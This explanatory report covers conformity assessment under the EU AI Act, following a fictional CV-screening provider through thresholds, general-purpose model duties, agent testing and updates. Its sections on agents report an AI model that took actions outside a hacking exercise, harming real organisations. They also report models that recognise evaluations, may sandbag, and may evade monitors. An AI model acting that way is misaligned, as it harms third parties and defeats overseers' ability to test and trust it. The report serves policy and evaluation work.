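Even with perfect measurements, Brenmark would have to decide which values are good enough. An obvious benchmark is a human doing the same job. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether that should be an average human or the best one, and whether the system has to do better on every measure. They suggest that software which replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while software that supports a family doctor might be useful even if it performs less well. The human benchmark is especially weak for recruitment, because Brenmark's bias may have come from recruiters' past decisions.

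*Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes setting a robustness threshold by taking the level the provider claimed in its technical documentation and subtracting the largest drop it is prepared to tolerate. If the result is below a minimum for the field, the minimum applies instead. If Brenmark claims 95%, tolerates a drop of 3 points and faces a minimum of 90%, its threshold is 92%. If it claims only 91%, the subtraction gives 88%, so the threshold is 90%. The minimum is essential because without it a provider could keep lowering the threshold by claiming less. It is supposed to come from a published benchmark or a harmonised standard, but Brenmark has no cited standard to take it from. The method still involves subjectivity, which in the paper's words is "surfaced and made auditable, not eliminated".

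Combining the measurements into one score can hide which errors a system makes. The F1 score, a popular average of precision and recall, is 64% for software that detects cancer with a precision of 90% and a recall of 50%. It is also 64% if the two figures are swapped, even though the first system misses half of all cancers and the second misses a tenth. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore favour reporting the measures separately.

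Small changes in the weights used to calculate a single trustworthiness score, such as the one Ferrario proposes, can change which of two systems ranks higher. Suppose one CV tool scores 94 for accuracy and 70 for fairness, and another scores 85 and 90. The first tool scores higher overall (86.8 to 86.5) if accuracy counts for 70% of the total, but the second scores higher (87 to 84.4) if accuracy counts for 60%.

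A provider must also meet every legal requirement, whereas an average score would let excellent cybersecurity make up for poor data. A profile that lists each property with its own limit fits the Act better. A single score with fixed weights can still be useful for tracking the same system over time, since a sudden drop would give the provider reason to investigate.

### Can process evidence fill the gaps?

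If nobody can state the right threshold, an assessor might instead check how carefully the provider chose its own. Bisconti and Galisai defend a version of this view in which providers build an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to its evidence and states the remaining risk. Standards would require providers to report uncertainty as well as results, and to supply test environments where others can repeat the measurements. Outputs could vary between runs as long as the measured properties stayed stable.

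From evidence of this kind, an assessor could see that Brenmark chose its limit after looking at the results, that it had no disabled applicants in the test set, or that it tried five explanation methods and reported one. The approach also works for properties without a good numerical measure, such as respect for fundamental rights. An assessor can check whether Brenmark asked older applicants what they thought of the tool and what Brenmark changed as a result. JRC takes a similar position on accuracy. It accepts that standards may be unable to prescribe thresholds for every system, and wants them to require providers to prove that their chosen thresholds are appropriate.

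Levy and Perl argue that this is not enough, because process documents contain no claim about the system's behaviour that a test could refute. They propose that a public authority first set an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies, much as legislators set a speed limit knowing that some accidents will still happen. A tester would then sample the system's behaviour under those conditions and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. The system would pass only if this bound were no higher than the authority's figure. Anyone could repeat the test without access to the model's internals.

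They claim more for their second stage than it can deliver. They illustrate it with automatic emergency braking and a permitted failure rate of one in a billion, and propose to calculate the upper limit on the failure rate with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound. At the 99% confidence they mention, that would require more than two billion billion sampled images. Part of their method also assumes that the model's confidence scores follow a bell curve after a suitable transformation, which they acknowledge is sometimes false. The certificate would not cover fairness, deliberate attacks or conditions outside the chosen range, which make up most of what applicants worry about with a tool like Brenmark's.

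The first stage is more convincing and does not depend on the second. A careful process can show that Brenmark measured the four-point gap honestly, but not that older applicants should have to accept it. Bisconti and Galisai concede something similar, since they want sector-specific standards to set the thresholds that general standards cannot. Both proposals therefore take the final decision away from the provider. An authority or a standards committee could, for instance, require a CV tool to shortlist equally qualified older applicants at a rate at least 80% of that for younger ones. Any dispute over the figure would be public, and Brenmark could calculate how many test applicants it needs to show that it complies.

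## Assessing general-purpose models and agents

Every measurement in an assessment depends on the system having a specific task. Brenmark sells its tool for ranking applicants, so a tester can count the good candidates it overlooks. A general-purpose AI model has no such task. One customer uses it to write birthday poems and another to summarise patients' notes, and the developer may know about neither. Yet under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, whom its test data must represent and how accurate it has to be.

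### A purpose that changes with each instruction

Agents, which act by operating other software, make this harder. Suppose a dentist in Ghent uses a general-purpose agent to manage her calendar. She tells it to read the forty applications in her inbox for a receptionist's job and invite the best five applicants to an interview. Screening job applicants is the use that makes Brenmark's tool high-risk, but nobody has assessed the agent for it.

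Under Article 25(1), anyone who changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. The Act does not specify whether a single typed instruction counts as such a change. If it does, the dentist needs technical documentation and a conformity assessment for software she cannot examine. If it does not, the developer may be responsible, since it could have foreseen the request. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification suggest that the developer is responsible if its marketing promotes high-risk uses, but a developer that advertises help with any office work is also promoting its use in recruitment, which is high-risk.

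### Separate duties for models and systems

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that others build on them. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to firms that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes this risk for any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

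Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must manage that risk, evaluate their models, protect them against attacks and report serious incidents to the AI Office (Technology's Legal Edge, *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect*, 2025). Neither article requires a conformity assessment.

| | General-purpose model | Model with systemic risk | High-risk system built on a model |
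|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Article 53 | Articles 53 and 55 | Articles 9 to 17 |
| Conformity assessment and CE mark | No | No | Yes |
| Supervisor | AI Office | AI Office | Usually a national authority; the AI Office for some systems |
| Duties apply from | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The split is sensible in principle, because a model developer cannot test for every use its customers will find, and Brenmark cannot determine whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. It works less well for a fault that begins in the model but causes harm in the system. If a model learned from the web to associate age with slowness, Article 53 does not oblige its developer to look for this association, and Brenmark may be unable to remove it.

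### What a system's provider needs from the model's supplier

If Brenmark builds the next version of its CV tool on a large language model from an outside supplier, it is still the tool's provider and must meet Articles 9 to 15 for the whole tool, including the supplier's model. Article 53 entitles it to a description of the model's architecture, size, licence and input formats, and to some information about the type and origin of the training data. Brenmark could not tell from this information how the model treats the CV of a 58-year-old.

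Brenmark can discover some of that by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in age. To explain or correct a gap, though, it needs the supplier to disclose known weaknesses and the results of any bias tests, and to give it enough access to run its own. It also needs notice from the supplier when the model changes, because its results hold only for the version it tested.

The AI Omnibus improved Brenmark's legal position by adding AI models to the list of components in Article 25(4) whose suppliers must have a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system. The agreement has to specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully. But the article does not set minimum contents, and a supplier with millions of customers has little reason to negotiate with a firm of forty people. The AI Office may recommend model contract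 terms, which Brenmark could at least cite in negotiations.

Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source components from the requirement for a written agreement, but not general-purpose models. Read literally, it requires Brenmark to have an agreement even with a developer that posts its model online, and Brenmark may find nobody willing to sign. But a downloaded model removes much of the need for an agreement, because Brenmark could keep the same version for years, test it as often as it liked and let an assessor examine its parameters.

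A different rule applies when someone turns an existing system into a high-risk one, as the dentist may have done. The amended Article 25(2) requires the original provider to supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Cautious developers will put this in their terms, so the new duty will probably bind few of the companies whose help the dentist would need.

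If the Lyon firm had built its face recognition software on another company's model, its notified body could still demand the parameters under Annex VII, but the firm would not have them. A market surveillance authority can ask the AI Office to enforce access to information about the underlying model if it cannot complete its investigation without it. The Act does not give notified bodies that option, so the firm would be wise to include the notified body's access in its contract with the supplier.

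### The safety chapter of the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides the details on how to evaluate a model that Article 55 leaves out. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk, not AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Signing is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. Unlike a harmonised standard, the Code gives no presumption of conformity.

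A signatory starts by identifying systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) identifies four that need particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. For each risk it identifies, the signatory describes scenarios in which harm could occur, then analyses the risk using model evaluations and other information. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, takes measures to reduce it, and keeps checking whether those measures work.

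A model may appear harmless if testers ask it to break into a computer only once and without tools, even though a determined criminal would get much more out of it. The Code therefore requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which means trying hard to bring out what a model can do, for example by giving it more computing time, better software tools or additional training. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), testers' effort must match the capabilities of likely misusers, and their methods must minimise deception by the model during the evaluation.

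Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators assess the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions, for providers that have already shown the model to be comparably safe and for those that cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should receive adequate access, for example to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures. This goes further than Annex VII, which lets a notified body see a model's parameters only as a last resort.

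The Code also requires signatories, under Commitment 8, to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study, turns this into a checklist. Those responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. But each signatory still decides for itself whether a systemic risk is acceptable, as Brenmark does with its four-point gap, though the possible harm here is far greater.

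### What outside evaluators receive

Evaluators have often worked with less than the Code envisages. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous. They add that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

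The non-profit evaluator METR has published the terms of some of its work. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement, using remote access to the model and some information from the company. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

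Both organisations deserve credit for these disclosures, and access seems to be improving. A later METR assessment of AI's role in Anthropic's research drew on much more internal information, and METR expects different terms for future reviews. But the companies have largely decided how much an evaluator sees. A notified body formally has weaker access to the model, but the law gives it a right to the data.

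### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

For a year, providers of general-purpose models had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. During that time, the AI Office received information and held technical dialogues with providers about their risk assessments, according to the European Commission's Q&A page. The Commission could use other laws to address problems on platforms. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the example of a formal investigation into X in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images appeared there.

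Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code.

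The Office has further powers over systems, including many agents, that a company builds on its own model. It can inspect the company's premises, question staff, order access to the system, require the company to keep data, and appoint independent experts. It can therefore examine an agent and its underlying model together, which a national authority investigating Brenmark cannot easily do.

In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents there had been recently, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). An open letter from three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to go further. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and called for the capacity to verify claims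 about computing power and evaluation results. The reliance on these declarations is probably the main weakness of the arrangement, because a fine of 3% will deter false claims only if someone can detect them.

### Turning the Act into benchmarks

In *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues made the first large attempt to test models directly against the Act. They grouped the Act's requirements under six principles similar to the expert group's, translated the requirements into technical ones, and matched those with existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They then tested twelve language models and found weaknesses mainly in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness.

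The models are now only of historical interest, but their results still illustrate how a high average can hide a low score in one area. Reuters reported at the time that the models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others all averaged at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, scored only 0.46 on discriminatory output. The scores also could not show legal compliance, because many of the requirements behind them apply to high-risk systems and not to models.

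In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues used a language model to sort about 195,000 questions from popular benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that matter for systemic risk. More than half of the relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A provider could therefore run all these benchmarks and learn almost nothing about loss of control, one of the four risks the Code emphasises.

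*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) takes a narrower approach, with questions about conformity for one specific use. This approach doesn't support general comparisons between models, but its questions fit the law better because the Act's requirements on accuracy and oversight depend on the use.

Benchmarks have other limits. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) objects that evaluations nearly always measure a model's outputs at one moment and not what happens to people afterwards. Even if a model answered 95% of questions about employment law correctly, that would not show whether recruiters reject everyone it scores below 60. Benchmarks also test only the model, while Brenmark's tool adds its own instructions, filters and screen design. And the questions may have been in the model's training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization.

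### Assessing agents

A tester can mark a single answer right or wrong, but an agent produces a long series of actions. If each step has a 99% chance of success and any error spoils the result, an agent completes a fifty-step task only about 60% of the time. Some errors also do more damage because they can't be undone. A recruiter can ignore a bad score from an AI system, but an agent can't take back job rejections it has sent to the wrong people.

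OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that the company had trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions, and staff observed failures that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues more generally that testing before release cannot fully anticipate behaviour in complex settings, and adds that competition discourages companies from evaluating thoroughly.

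Testing an agent can cause harm. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and the model ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's general release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An assessor can avoid this by isolating the agent, but isolation makes the test less like real use.

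One practical way to restore something like a fixed purpose is to assess an agent together with its permissions. An agent that can open the dentist's calendar but not her inbox cannot rank job applicants, whatever she asks of it. An assessor could list the software the agent may use and the actions that need a person's approval, then test it within those limits. Customers would lose some of the flexibility they pay for, but the assessor would have a bounded system to examine.

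### Models that suspect a test

Testing before sale assumes that a product will behave in use as it does in the laboratory. A helmet cannot detect that it is being tested, but some AI models now show signs of distinguishing tests from real tasks, and may behave differently in each.

In 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research trained two models to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information relevant to a task. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reports that these actions became roughly thirty times rarer, but that the models often detected that they were being tested. The researchers therefore could not easily tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

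Such signs have since become common. In December 2026 the UK institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026). In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Anthropic's own audit used a stricter measure, in which judges looked for evidence inside the model that it took the situation for a test and that this affected a substantive choice. They found such evidence in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

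Neither figure shows that the model behaves better in tests than elsewhere. An assessor most needs an estimate of how test awareness changes the model's behaviour, in direction and in size, but the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no such estimate.

A model might also do worse in a test than in use. Suppose an agent can complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but completes only 20 when it suspects it is being tested for dangerous capabilities. An assessor who saw only the test would have no reason to doubt the score of 20, and would think the agent safer than it is.

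Passing a test can mean much less if agents recognise that they are being tested. Suppose one agent in ten behaves badly in use, and a test catches 80% of the bad agents while passing all the good ones. An agent that passes then has about a 2% chance of being bad. If bad agents recognise the test nine times out of ten and behave well whenever they do, the test catches only 8% of the bad agents. An agent that passes now has about a 9% chance of being bad, compared with 10% before testing. More tests of the same kind would help little if the agents recognised those too.

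However, models do not always behave better when they suspect a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the UK incident in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated, and went ahead. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think that nothing is real. This advice is sound because a model that wrongly concludes it is in a simulation could do the same damage in real use. A passed test, however, may not be informative if the model suspected it was being tested.

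The problem is also smaller for simple systems. If Brenmark's tool receives one CV at a time in a standard format, a test built from past applications gives it the same kind of input as real use. An agent that works across email accounts and websites has many more chances to detect that its test environment is artificial.

### Monitoring in use and deeper access

A notified body could give an agent matched tasks that differ only in cues that might suggest it is being tested, and see whether its behaviour changes. The provider could add results from a trial in real-world conditions under Article 60 of the AI Act.

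Another remedy is to monitor agents after release. Companies commonly use a second AI model that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning and can block a harmful step. The UK institute considers monitoring still useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Monitoring can limit the damage from a poor pre-sale assessment, but it cannot replace a good one, because any harm the monitor misses falls on the people the agent affects.

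Developers could also give assessors more information about their models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) asks developers to publish five indicators, including how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects how it works. Each has already been disclosed by at least one leading developer, so the request is feasible. Since most of these figures come from the developers, the paper also recommends an audit across companies, by evaluators working inside them or by an independent verification body.

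The AI Office already has the legal power to obtain such access for general-purpose models. Notified bodies have a more modest power under Annex VII to attach conditions to a high-risk agent's certificate. They could limit the agent to a stated set of tools and require a person to approve irreversible actions. They could set these conditions without knowing whether the agent recognised that it was being tested.

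## Keeping an assessment valid after a system changes

Brenmark will assess one version of its CV-screening tool before the launch in spring 2028, then keep changing the tool by fixing bugs and retraining the model on newer applications. If a later version runs on a supplier's language model, the supplier will replace that model from time to time. Employers may also use the tool in ways Brenmark never tested.

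An assessment can go out of date even if nobody changes the system. If applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots, a CV-screening tool will receive a kind of text it was not tested on. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a less obvious case. One AI system in a hospital estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. If the first system's provider recalibrates it, the ward system may perform worse, although its own provider has changed nothing.

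Under the AI Act, a system may need a new conformity assessment if it is changed, but not if only the world around it changes. The system must still meet the Act's requirements, so the provider has to monitor it and correct any faults.

### When a change requires a new assessment

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces defines a substantial modification as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects the system's compliance with Articles 8 to 15 or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

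Changes foreseen in the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so a provider can assess many updates in advance. Annex IV requires a detailed description of any predetermined changes to the system and its performance, along with the measures that will keep it compliant. A provider that does this well can assess a type of update once and then make updates of that type for years.

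It is less clear when a change affects compliance. A bug fix that makes a system more accurate affects how well it meets Article 15, so on a literal reading every improvement could be substantial. Recital 128 even includes changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. The Blue Guide, the Commission's guide to EU product rules, is more practical. In Schnurr's summary, a change is substantial if the product needs extra safeguards because the change goes beyond the first risk assessment, adds a new danger or makes an existing one worse. Software updates that do not affect compliance can count as maintenance.

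*Article 96* requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission scheduled them for 2026 in its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but does not appear to have published them by early December. The draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only classification, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*.

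### Four changes to the CV-screening tool

If Brenmark fixes a bug that made the tool read two-column CVs in the wrong order, it normally needs no new assessment, because the fixed tool does what the documentation already claims. Brenmark should still rerun its tests. If younger applicants use two columns more often, the fix could widen the gap between them and older applicants, and a fix that broke one of the limits in the documentation would no longer count as maintenance.

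**Scheduled retraining.** Brenmark retrains the model every January on the previous year's applications. It needs no new assessment if it planned the retraining properly. Stating that the model will be retrained yearly is not enough, because Annex IV also requires information about performance. A useful plan would state what data Brenmark will use, which tests each version must pass, and what limits apply. For example, if the plan lets older applicants score at most two points below equally qualified younger ones, Brenmark would hold back a version with a four-point gap until it had corrected the fault.

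Article 43(4) expressly protects planned changes in systems that "continue to learn" after sale. Brenmark's model learns only when an engineer retrains it, so it is slightly unclear whether this protection applies. That should make no difference, because the definition of substantial modification excludes foreseen changes in any system.

**A swapped language model.** The supplier withdraws the version that Brenmark tested and offers a successor. For Schnurr, whether a new assessment is needed depends on what the first one anticipated. It probably is, because the system relies mostly on the model and Brenmark could not have described the performance of a model that did not yet exist.

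Brenmark might have written in its plan that it would adopt any successor model that passes the same tests. But it chose those tests with the old model in mind, and the new one may have other weaknesses, such as obeying instructions hidden in a CV. If such a general plan were valid, almost any change would count as "foreseen". Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment, and under internal control no outsider reviews that choice before sale.

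**Use for promotion decisions.** A retailer that bought the tool for recruitment starts using it to choose staff for promotion, and feeds it performance reviews and attendance records. Schnurr considers a nearly identical case likely to be a substantial modification. Annex III lists promotion separately from recruitment, and Brenmark tested neither the new use nor the new data. Under Article 25(1), the retailer becomes the provider of the modified system and must assess it. Brenmark must help by providing documentation and access for testing. It probably cannot avoid this duty by forbidding customers to turn the tool into a high-risk system, because the tool is already high-risk.

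The answer is less certain if the retailer uploads its employees' CVs without altering the tool. A substantial modification is a change to the system, and the Act defines a system's purpose by what the provider writes, not what a customer does. On that reading, the retailer has only broken its duty to follow the instructions for use, and nobody has to assess the tool for promotions. This would be odd, since the employees face much the same risk whether or not the retailer alters the tool.

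Schnurr also mentions employers who extend such a tool from entry-level jobs to all vacancies, or lower the shortlist cut-off through a setting the provider offers. A lower cut-off can greatly change who gets an interview, even if the code stays the same. Brenmark would be wise to test the full range of settings before launch and block any it has not tested.

Small changes can also add up. If each yearly retraining widens the age gap by one point, and Brenmark compares each version only with the one before, each of four updates will look harmless while the gap grows by four points. Schnurr suggests periodic reviews of whether minor updates have together become substantial, but warns of the extra burden. Brenmark could get much of the benefit with little extra work by comparing every version with the one it originally assessed.

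### When a changed system is still the same system

Ferrario also compares a system with a fixed starting point, but for a philosophical reason. Recital 128 treats a substantially modified system as a new AI system, so he reads the rule as a theory of identity. Philosophers have long asked whether a ship is still the same ship after carpenters replace every plank. Ferrario adapts an answer by Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, who identify an object more by its purpose and how it is supposed to work in its setting than by its parts.

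On his test, an AI system remains the same between two dates if three things are unchanged:

- its function, such as ranking job applicants
- its trustworthiness profile, meaning the documented commitments on accuracy, fairness and so on
- its trustworthiness level, a combined measure of how well it keeps those commitments

The level moves in steps because a provider would divide the possible results into a few bands, such as high, medium and low. The provider would ignore small movements within a band but consider a new assessment if the system crossed into another. Ferrario gives the example of hospital triage software whose provider retrains it every night for about a month during an outbreak, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new type of explanation. The provider insists that it is the same system because its accuracy is stable. Under Ferrario's test, it is a different system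 because its commitments are different, unless the provider had planned for the changes.

The fixed bands are a good idea because they catch slow drift and require the provider to declare what it will measure before it knows the results. The test works less well for the swapped language model. If the new model serves the same purpose under the same commitments and stays in the same band, the CV tool counts as the same system, however much the two models differ internally. That is reassuring only if the profile covers everything that could go wrong. Replacing a part that the provider cannot fully examine is itself a reason to test again.

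A combined level also lets one property make up for another. Suppose Brenmark weighted accuracy and fairness equally, and retraining took a tool from 90 on both to 98 for accuracy and 82 for fairness. The tool would still average 90 and so keep its identity. Ferrario defends combining the properties because separate checks could raise needless alarms over small deviations. But Ferrario's bands would also allow Brenmark to give each property its own tolerance. If it defined the top band as at least 88 on both, the retrained tool would drop out of that band.

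Under a strict reading of the test, an improved system also counts as a new one, because its level has changed. Ferrario writes mostly about declines, and a decline is the better trigger for a new assessment, because providers would improve their systems less often if every improvement required one.

A verdict of "same" or "new" is also too coarse for legal purposes. After Brenmark swaps the model, its evidence on logging may still be valid even if its evidence on bias is not. Under the Blue Guide, a provider need not repeat tests on aspects that a change does not affect. Ferrario's profile lists commitments, measures and limits, which helps the provider identify the results it has to renew.

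Ferrario is most persuasive about two systems on sale at the same time. Brenmark may sell its tool under several names and with different settings. If an authority finds age bias in one retailer's copy, it must decide whether the finding applies to the others. The Act has no test for this when a system is not part of a regulated product. Ferrario would treat two copies as the same system only if they share a purpose, a profile and a current level.

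### Systems already on the market

The lack of such a test also matters for the exemption in Article 111(2), which covers the tool that Brenmark's competitor launches in November 2027 until the competitor significantly changes its design. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, extends this exemption in a recital to later units of the same "type and model", but does not define either word for software. If the competitor tailors its tool to a new customer in 2029, an authority will have no agreed way to tell whether the tool is still the same model.

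Recital 177 of the AI Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification. However, a modification is substantial only if the provider did not foresee it in the first conformity assessment, and an exempt system never had one. A provider might argue that its old development plans should count instead. The stricter reading seems better, under which any update that affects compliance ends the exemption because no assessment covered it.

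Either way, the exemption discourages improvement, because a competitor that redesigns its model to remove a bias risks losing the exemption. The exemption also covers deployers, so employers who use the old tool escape the Act's duties for high-risk systems, though data protection and discrimination law still apply to them.

AI components of the EU's large databases for borders, visas and policing must comply by 31 December 2030, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Other systems intended for public authorities must comply almost five months earlier.

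### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life and to check whether it still meets the requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems, as on the hospital ward. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, and the original Act required the Commission to prescribe a template for the plan by February 2026. Under the AI Omnibus, the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to tools like Brenmark's. This gives providers more flexibility but will make it harder for authorities to compare plans.

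Monitoring takes a lot of data. Suppose the age gap has grown from two points to four, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 95% confidence level, Brenmark needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 2² = 392 applicants over 55, and as many comparable younger ones. An employer with 20 older applicants a month would take about 20 months to reach that number. Brenmark could reach it in one month by pooling data from 20 such employers. Deployers must monitor a system according to its instructions for use and inform the provider where relevant, so Brenmark should specify in the instructions which data it needs.

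Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report once it has established that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure.

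These deadlines suit accidents better than discrimination, which may show up only across hundreds of rankings. Brenmark could be said to learn of an incident when it first sees a four-point gap, when it has ruled out chance, or when a court finds that an employer broke the law. A provider that has to report itself will be tempted to choose the latest of these. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025, according to MLex's *AI users, developers see draft EU guidance, template for serious incident reporting* (2025). The duty starts to apply together with the other high-risk rules, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, so there is still time to settle which moment counts.

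### Who checks after the first assessment

In both procedures, the provider monitors the system and reports incidents, but a notified body adds outside checks. Under Article 44, the Lyon firm's certificate for its face recognition software lasts at most four years, while certificates for AI in regulated products, such as the mammography software, last at most five. The notified body can renew a certificate after a reassessment, and can suspend or withdraw it if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not correct it in time.

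The Lyon firm must also tell its notified body about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The body then decides whether the firm needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. The AI Omnibus extended Annex VII's audits to regulated products but did not extend this rule on reporting changes, so the medical device rules determine when the mammography firm needs approval for a change.

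| | CV-screening tool (internal control) | Face recognition (notified body) |
|---|---|---|
| Who first decides whether a change is substantial | The provider | The notified body |
| Expiry | None | After four years at most |
| Outside audits of the quality management system | None required | Periodic |
| Outside tests after sale | Only by an authority | By the notified body or an authority |
| Who can act against a faulty system | An authority | An authority; the notified body can withdraw the certificate |

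If Brenmark never makes a substantial modification, its assessment from 2028 will still be valid in 2040. An expiry date for internal assessments would be a cheap improvement. It would require Brenmark to repeat its tests every few years, even if it believed nothing important had changed, though Brenmark would still be assessing itself.

The market surveillance authority is the main outside check on Brenmark. It can demand the documentation and the training and test data, inspect the premises, and obtain the source code if other methods are not enough. If it finds that the tool breaks the rules and endangers people's rights, it can order Brenmark, within 15 working days at most, to correct the tool, stop selling it or disable copies already in use. Under Article 82 it can also act against a system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk, which is useful when the requirements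 are so open-ended.

An equality body can help start such an investigation. Under the amended Article 77, it can obtain Brenmark's documentation through the authority. If the documentation does not show whether discrimination occurred, it can ask the authority to organise a test. The process is longer for a competitor that built its CV tool on its own general-purpose model, because the national authority would have to refer its suspicions to the AI Office, which has up to four months to say whether it will act.

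Fines are a weaker deterrent for a firm of Brenmark's size. Large companies that breach the requirements face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small firms the limit is the lower of the two. If retraining the model to reduce the age gap would cost half a year's revenue, a fine of 3% of turnover would not persuade Brenmark to do it. The threat of an order to take the tool off the market would, if Brenmark thought an authority was likely to check.

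## Voluntary certificates and assessment catalogues

Under internal control, Brenmark writes its own declaration of conformity. If an employer wants an outside opinion before buying the CV-screening tool, Brenmark has to pay for an assessment that the AI Act does not require. The many options include company audits by certifiers, questionnaires from research institutes for examining AI systems, and seals sold by testing firms. Few of these have any legal effect under the Act, and a company can earn the most established certificate without anyone testing its software.

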